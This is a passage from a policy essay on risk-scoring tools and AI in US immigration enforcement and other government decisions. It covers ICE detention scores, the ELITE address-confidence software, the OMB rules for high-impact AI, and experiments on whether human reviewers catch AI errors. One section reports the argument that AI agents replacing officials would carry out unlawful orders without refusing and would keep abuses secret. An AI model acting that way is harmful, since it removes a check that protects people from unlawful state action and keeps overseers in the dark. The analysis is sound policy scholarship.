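A detainee can do little to contest an officer's general impression. Chugh argues that risk tools could change this by helping detainees present evidence and making decisions more impartial. Until 2017, judges in Harris County, Texas, set bail using reports that did not always cover the same facts, and there were unwritten rules, such as requiring homeless defendants to give an address. The county then adopted the Public Safety Assessment, which uses the same nine factors for everyone, mostly age and criminal history.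 A defence lawyer knows these factors in advance and can check each one against the records.

Under ICE's 2015 scoring rules, the date of entry alone could change the flight-risk rating of a man with a settled home and family from low to high. If an officer had typed in the wrong date, the man could have used a dated lease to get the rating corrected. But ICE kept the rules secret, so he would have had no reason to look for the lease.

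But a fixed list of factors can also narrow the hearing, because a judge who sees a score may lose interest in facts that do not affect it. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, leaves out employment and addiction treatment. Disclosure also does little for someone whose points are all correct.

Chugh wants either an independent body to design ICE's tool or Congress to write the factors into law. Chugh also wants immigration judges to run the tool instead of ICE officers. Judges would be an improvement, but they work for the Justice Department, which in 2018 took a case away from a Philadelphia judge who thought a young migrant had not had enough notice of his hearing.

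Chugh also points to New Jersey, where the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell by 43.9 percent from the end of 2015 to the end of 2018. The state adopted the Public Safety Assessment in that period, but it also largely stopped using money bail, which probably explains much of the fall. Nobody has tested whether people who can see their scores win more of their hearings. A court could test this by giving the full scoring sheet to a randomly chosen half of detainees.

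### What corrected the systems

| System | Notice | Reasons | Appeal | Who decides | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana parole | Letter | Risk rating | No hearing | Score, by law | Legislature, making it stricter |
| Israeli phone tracking | Text message | Vague | Hotline | Health Ministry | Supreme Court |
| Zhengzhou red codes | Code turns red | None | None known | City officials | Public outcry |
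| Chicago list | Visit, for some | Very few | None known | Police commanders | End of funding |
| Pasco list | Deputies' visits | Withheld | None known | Sheriff's office | Press and lawsuit |
| Allegheny screening | Not of score | None for score | Only against removal | Hotline staff | County's own revisions |
| ICE detention | Not of score | Score withheld | Bond hearing | ICE supervisor | ICE, then a court |
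| Home Office IPIC | None | None | None known | Caseworker | Nothing yet |
| No Fly List | Letter, on request | Partial | Written, then court | TSA head | Lawsuit |
| COMPAS in Wisconsin | Score shown | Method secret | Higher court | Sentencing judge | Court-ordered warnings |

In Israel, individual appeals freed thousands of people from quarantine, but the ministry kept sending messages based on the same rule. The successful appeals became a problem for the programme only after officials added them up and reported the total.

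Lawsuits on behalf of many people did more to change the rules. They restricted the Israeli tracking and forced the US government to tell travellers whether they were on the No Fly List, and the Home Office dropped its visa tool under the threat of a ruling. But winning in court did not always change what officials did. ICE's New York office kept using its altered program after the injunction, and the four men in *Kashem* stayed on the No Fly List under the better procedure they had helped bring about.

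These cases depended on somebody first discovering the practice. In Pasco County, a newspaper uncovered it and published its investigation six months before the families sued. The sheriff's checks had almost stopped by 2022, well before the settlement, so publicity may have done as much as the lawsuit to curb them. But ProPublica's stories about Louisiana did not bring back the cancelled parole hearings.

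Auditors were good at counting errors but could not order anyone to fix them. Israel's State Comptroller published figures showing how few tracked contacts were infected, months before the court acted. Chicago's inspector general reported on the police list only after the department had shut it down.

Most of these ten systems are known only because something went wrong in public, so they are not a fair sample. Newspapers and law reports rarely cover an agency that quietly fixes its scoring after a few well-founded appeals. Ordinary appeals may therefore correct more errors than the table suggests.

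## Oversight of more capable decision systems

Most of the tools in these cases were simple. Pasco's computer added up points, and Israel's phone tracking applied one rule about distance and time. Governments can now buy a system that reads whole case files, including officials' notes, and checks them against other databases. Nobody can rerun the cases with such a system, but the causes of the failures are known well enough to infer which failures it might have prevented.

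A more capable system would probably have prevented many mistakes of fact. Better location data would have kept Israelis who had only been on another floor out of quarantine. Software that compared names, dates of birth and photographs across the Home Office's records could have found some of the people listed under the wrong identity. A system that read prison medical notes could have accounted for Calvin Alexander's near-blindness, which was not included in his score. More information of this kind should also help distinguish dangerous people from harmless ones, although rare violence may remain hard to predict.

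Better software would not have fixed a bad choice of which outcome to predict. A more capable version of Allegheny County's model would predict child removals better, including any that reflect officials' unfairness to some families. ICE was making policy when it gave 14 points for a recent illegal entry, and a better program would have carried out that policy just as well. A more accurate list would not have shown Chicago's commanders how to help the people on it.

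Software might speed up appeals. It could have compared an Israeli caller's account with the location data in seconds, relieving the overloaded hotline. But Alexander could regain his parole hearing only if the law changed.

### Addresses and tips

ICE already uses language models for narrower tasks than predicting behaviour. Its ELITE software, supplied by the data company Palantir, went into operation in June 2025. According to *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's public inventory of AI systems, the models extract addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records. The software gives officers leads with addresses attached, and the officers decide which ones to act on.

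ELITE does more than the entry describes. 404 Media's *'ELITE'*, based partly on internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony, reported that the software maps potential deportation targets and provides a dossier on each person. Officers use the map to find areas where many potential targets may live. ELITE also gives a "confidence score" for each person's current address, using data from the health department and other sources.

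The confidence score estimates where someone lives now, not what that person will do, so it is not a risk score. Officers who rely on it can still go to the wrong home. If addresses scored at 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time, one in five visits to those addresses will be to a home where the target does not live. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* raises the question of whether such a score can help justify an arrest or a warrant.

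Another ICE system uses a language model to process tips from the public. The model writes a short English summary of each web tip, whatever its original language, and recommends a case category from a fixed list, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. The model does not estimate whether the tip is true or whether the person named is dangerous, but the category helps analysts find urgent tips, so a mistake could bring an investigator to someone's door sooner or leave a serious threat waiting. A summary could also omit a detail that casts doubt on the tip, such as a quarrel between the sender and the person accused. Analysts can read the original, but they may not always do so, since the summary is meant to save them time.

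### The rules for high-impact AI

Federal agencies have to follow rules set by the White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget. The current ones are in the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum of 3 April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. For a high-impact system, an agency must:

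- test it before use, in a way that reflects real conditions;
- write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, benefits and likely harms, and have someone who did not develop it review the assessment;
- monitor it for harm and for changes in performance;
- train the people who use it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
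- let users and the public give feedback.

Agencies had 365 days to comply, until 3 April 2026, and then had to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet the requirements. The memorandum presumes that some uses are high-impact, including risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement and assessments of foreign nationals for detention. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing.

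These rules cover many of the problems in the earlier cases. For example, an agency would have to reassess a system after a major change, which should include an update like the one that removed ICE's release recommendations in 2017. But the rules have large gaps. They do not bind states, counties or local police. They exempt small, short pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously impede critical operations. They also exclude software that only follows rules written by people. ICE's detention program used points and thresholds that officials had set, so the agency could argue that the program was exempt.

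The department's January 2026 inventory listed 238 uses of AI, of which 55 were high-impact and 49 were "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. ELITE was among the 49. The department accepted that Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents identify people by face or fingerprint, was high-impact. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that agents had been using the app since May 2025, but that ICE had not finished the impact assessment or set up an appeal process.

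In July 2026, about three months after the deadline, the department published an update. It had filled in most of the missing safeguards for high-impact systems, but FedScoop also found changes that were harder to interpret:

| System | Change in July 2026 | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| Customs identity app for travellers | No longer high-impact; safeguard details erased | None |
| Visa applicant database with facial recognition | No longer high-impact | Works as a search tool and is not a principal basis for decisions |
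| ICE licence plate reader | Moved from deployed back to pilot; safeguard details erased | None |
| Airport security "Answer Engine" | Raised to high-impact, with safeguards described | None for the change; appeals "not applicable" |
| AskTSA, an aid for customer service staff | Entry deleted | None |

The licence plate reader had been operating since September 2025. Calling it a pilot exempts it from the safeguards only if its use is limited in scale and duration, and the inventory does not show that it is. The department also retired four systems, including the Hurricane Score.

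Some of these changes may have been justified, and publishing the inventory lets outsiders notice them. But a reader cannot tell whether the systems with late entries met the requirements in April or agents kept using them unlawfully until July. The list may also be incomplete. In February 2025 the department's inspector general reported that the department had at first left out 66 uses, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

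### When human review ends the scrutiny

Under the memorandum, a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but the department has used human oversight as a reason to exempt systems. It says that ELITE only supplies addresses, and that officers check them and base enforcement decisions on a full investigation. By this reasoning, the output is not a principal basis for any decision.

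The first part of this argument has some force, because an address is not an instruction to arrest anybody. But if officers choose a neighbourhood because ELITE shows many targets' addresses there, that choice affects the people living there even if officers carefully check each name before an arrest.

The second part assumes that human review affects decisions. Under the department's reasoning, an agency that adds a human reviewer can avoid the duty to test whether human review works. TechDispatch (2025), a European data protection paper on human oversight, examines the assumption that a human supervisor prevents a decision from being automated. ICE's supervisors reviewed every detention recommendation and almost never rejected one.

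An agency could find out whether a system's output is a principal basis for its decisions by hiding the output in a random sample of cases, as the Home Office could with IPIC. If staff made nearly the same decisions without the output, it would not be a principal basis. If many decisions changed, the agency would have to treat the system as high-impact, however many people had signed off on each decision.

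### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

Several recent experiments tested reviewers by giving them biased or wrong advice. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked 1,411 bank and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to lend to or hire. Some received advice from an AI system trained to ignore gender and nationality, and others from a system trained only for accuracy, which favoured men and Germans. Participants followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one. In later interviews, they generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

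Reviewers may be especially bad at correcting an AI system that is too harsh. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark. When the mark was too low, the experts' revised marks were 22 percent further from the correct one if the original was labelled as AI-produced than if it was labelled as human-produced. Marking student work is very different from deciding whether to detain someone, but unjustified harshness is the error that matters most to a person facing a coercive intervention.

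A language model can also write reasons for its advice, and fluent reasons might either expose a mistake or make it more convincing. Two experiments found different effects. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations made people more likely to follow correct advice but no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations helped people answering questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, both to follow correct advice and to reject wrong advice.

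| | Followed correct advice | Corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, no explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, with explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| LSAT questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT questions, answer with AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The difference may depend on whether the reader can check the reasoning. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can find the faulty step in an explanation. Even so, people who were given explanations left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

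The most encouraging result comes from a task in which reviewers could check the advice against documents. When someone sued for a debt does not respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default, which can lead to deductions from the debtor's wages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 such rulings in Los Angeles and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented judgment, and 10 percent had another defect that should have reduced the amount. Court staff had about four minutes for each case, and files averaged 55 pages.

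The team built an assistant that judged whether a claim met each legal requirement and quoted the passages it relied on. Software first checked that the quotations appeared in the file. The team then trained 66 law students to review cases and randomly assigned some of them to use the assistant. Those who had it were correct about 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26 percent less time. They caught 94 percent of the claims that asked for too much money, compared with 61 percent for students without it. For most requirements, students with the assistant were also more accurate than the assistant alone.

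The assistant did not help students notice gaps in the proof of who owned the debt; both groups missed half of the six cases with such gaps. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that students without it had judged correctly. They also had up to ten minutes a case, more than twice what the court's staff get, so staff in a busy court might make this error more often.

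A quotation lets a reviewer check a fact quickly. An ICE officer, for example, could use one to check an address against a warrant. Quotations would be much less useful for checking a forecast, because no passage in a file shows whether someone will commit a crime, and a system could quote a prisoner's record perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Outside the laboratory, officials often resist automated advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little evidence that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. In the randomised bail trial, judges followed the recommendation about 70 percent of the time, and in Virginia the influence of sentencing recommendations fell over the years. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann and Fitzpatrick found that caseworkers seldom changed a decision to match a score, partly because the score lacked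 context. ICE officers defer more, perhaps because they lack judges' independence, as Hausman suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that over-reliance on automated advice appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

Training seems to change how officials use AI. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial among 1,559 Pakistani judges. Some received a language model called JudgeGPT with training in how to use it, and others received the same tool with only a general course on technology. Tool-specific training quadrupled use and shifted it from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are hard to check, towards tasks such as improving a text. Courts with the median share of judges trained on the tool resolved about 6 percent more cases a year, and appeals did not rise. This is only partly reassuring about quality,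 since many people with a good case never appeal.

Reviewers may become less watchful as systems improve and mistakes become rare. If a system is wrong in 10 percent of cases and reviewers correct 60 percent of its mistakes, four in every 100 decisions remain wrong. If a better system is wrong in 2 percent of cases but reviewers correct only 20 percent of its mistakes, 1.6 in every 100 remain wrong. The better system does less harm overall, but a person it misjudges is less likely to have the mistake corrected in review and so depends more on an appeal.

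### Software that does not refuse

Review can also fail when the order itself is unlawful. Legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter argue in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026) that replacing officials with AI would remove a check on presidential power. A president has to act through subordinates, who may refuse an order because they think it is wrong or fear prosecution under a later president. The law also protects them from dismissal for refusing to break it. AI agents would have none of these reasons to refuse unless someone designed them to.

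Officials can also tell Congress or the press what they have seen, whereas the government would build its AI systems to keep secrets. Software can act fast enough to do harm before a court can intervene, and it can act online without revealing that the government is behind it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the existing checks were designed for a government staffed by people. They do not oppose government use of AI, and they differ among themselves over how large its role should be.

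In *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, Mackler (2026) argues that immigration enforcement already has some of these problems. ICE was using about 42 AI tools in May 2024, but the public inventory listed 23. Its plans for monitoring social media involve nearly 30 contractors and a platform that can analyse more than 8 billion posts a day. That is over 250 million posts a day for each contractor, so people could review only what the software selected.

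The earlier cases partly support the argument. Royce Rodgers, a former corporal, helped the public learn how Pasco's deputies treated families, and software that enabled the same visits could not be expected to alert a newspaper. But human staff were an unreliable safeguard. In Zhengzhou, three officials helped two others give depositors false red codes, and ICE's staff applied the 2017 update across the country. The cases probably understate how often officials refuse bad orders, because quiet refusals would rarely become known.

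Discretion can also make decisions harsher. In 2017, before ICE's program stopped recommending release, officers rejected well over half of its recommendations to release people. If software had made the decisions by the program's rules, more people would have gone home. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that reasonable people disagree about how much officials should be able to slow down an elected president.

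Whether a system obeys every instruction is also a design choice. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government systems could automatically comply with court orders or report abuses to Congress. This would be valuable if it worked, but the executive branch would buy and configure the software meant to restrain it. Someone would also have to decide how the system should treat orders whose legality is disputed, such as those based on ICE's current reading of the detention law.

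Automation can make abuse easier to prove. Hausman could measure the effect of ICE's 2017 update because the program had recorded both its recommendations and the officers' decisions. An official's private reluctance to release people leaves no such record. But the records help only if outsiders can get them, which in ICE's case took lawsuits.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) suggests that Congress approve advanced AI before the executive uses it for the functions most open to abuse. This requirement would have exposed ICE's software changes to public debate, but it would not have helped Louisiana's prisoners, because the legislature itself made the score a bar to parole. Requiring approval would also add procedure, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that American law has responded to increasingly complex agencies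 by adding more and more procedural requirements, which slow them down without giving the public control.

### Testing the proposals against the cases

An independent audit before use would probably have found ICE's coding mistake about protection orders, since anyone comparing the program with the statute could have seen it. It might also have caught a feedback loop in the Hurricane Score, which, Mackler writes, factored in how closely ICE was already monitoring a person. The federal rules require a reviewer who did not develop the system, but that reviewer still works for the agency. Mackler wants independent auditors, who would have less reason than agency employees to approve a tool the agency had already bought.

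A one-time audit would have missed later changes, such as the new use of Louisiana's treatment score and ICE's removal of the release option. Auditors also need the power to stop a system, which Israel's State Comptroller lacked.

Publishing error rates would help only if they applied to the threshold at which officials act, since overall accuracy can be high even when many flags are wrong. An agency should publish how many people it flagged, how many of them had the predicted outcome, and how many it missed. Israel's figures let judges and the public debate whether the quarantines were worthwhile. For people it detains, an agency would have to estimate the figures from the outcomes of similar people it released.

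ICE could easily calculate and publish how often ELITE's addresses were right at each confidence level, because officers who visit an address often learn whether the target lives there. For tips, it could have analysts categorise a random sample without seeing the model's recommendations, then count how often their categories differed from those recommendations.

A public log of changes to thresholds and recommendations takes little effort to keep, and would have been most useful against ICE. In an entry for 5 June 2017, ICE would have had to record that the program could no longer recommend release, who had approved the change, and how many more people the agency expected to detain, so lawyers would have known what to challenge. The Home Office's worry about gaming is a reason to leave some weights out of the log, but migrants could not have exploited knowing that release was no longer an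 option. In Zhengzhou, a log would also have had to cover changes to individual codes, and officials willing to break the rules might have entered a false reason.

None of these measures would show whether the response to a flag does any good. That requires a trial of the intervention, like the one that tested READI's offer of work and therapy. Colorado's trial was also useful, but it tested access to a score rather than an intervention. Chicago's police never ran an intervention trial for their list.

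Trials have limits, especially when the outcome is rare. People on Chicago's first list had a 0.7 percent risk of being killed within a year. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 6,700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of that risk, but the list had only 426 names. A broader outcome makes a trial feasible. About 16 percent of READI's control group were victims of a violent gun crime or arrested for one within 18 months, and a trial with about 255 people in each group would have the same chance of detecting a halving of that rate.

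Detaining people at random would usually be wrong, but an agency could offer supervised release to a random half of the people it would otherwise detain, or introduce a tool in randomly chosen offices first.

Under federal rules, agencies must already stop using a system that lacks the required safeguards, but each agency judges its own compliance and no system is suspended automatically. With automatic suspension, permission to use a system would expire on a fixed date unless the agency had published its tests, error rates and appeal process. Mackler proposes something similar under a 2002 law that requires privacy assessments for new government information systems. The agency that handles asylum claims expanded a tool that flags suspicious applications to nationwide use before the tool's privacy assessment had been approved, and did not tell applicants when it flagged them.

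Expiry dates have a mixed record. In Israel, the police power to check quarantined people's phone locations lapsed for good, but ministers kept renewing the contact tracing. An expiry date works better if renewal depends on evidence checked by someone outside the agency.

Suspension can also do harm. If a county switched off a score like Colorado's over missing paperwork, more children might be injured. At ICE in 2017, switching off the program would have returned the decision to officers who were already refusing most releases. A suspension rule must specify what replaces the system. For detention, the safest replacement would be a prompt hearing before an independent judge. A child protection agency could keep using the score for a short fixed period while it completed the missing tests.
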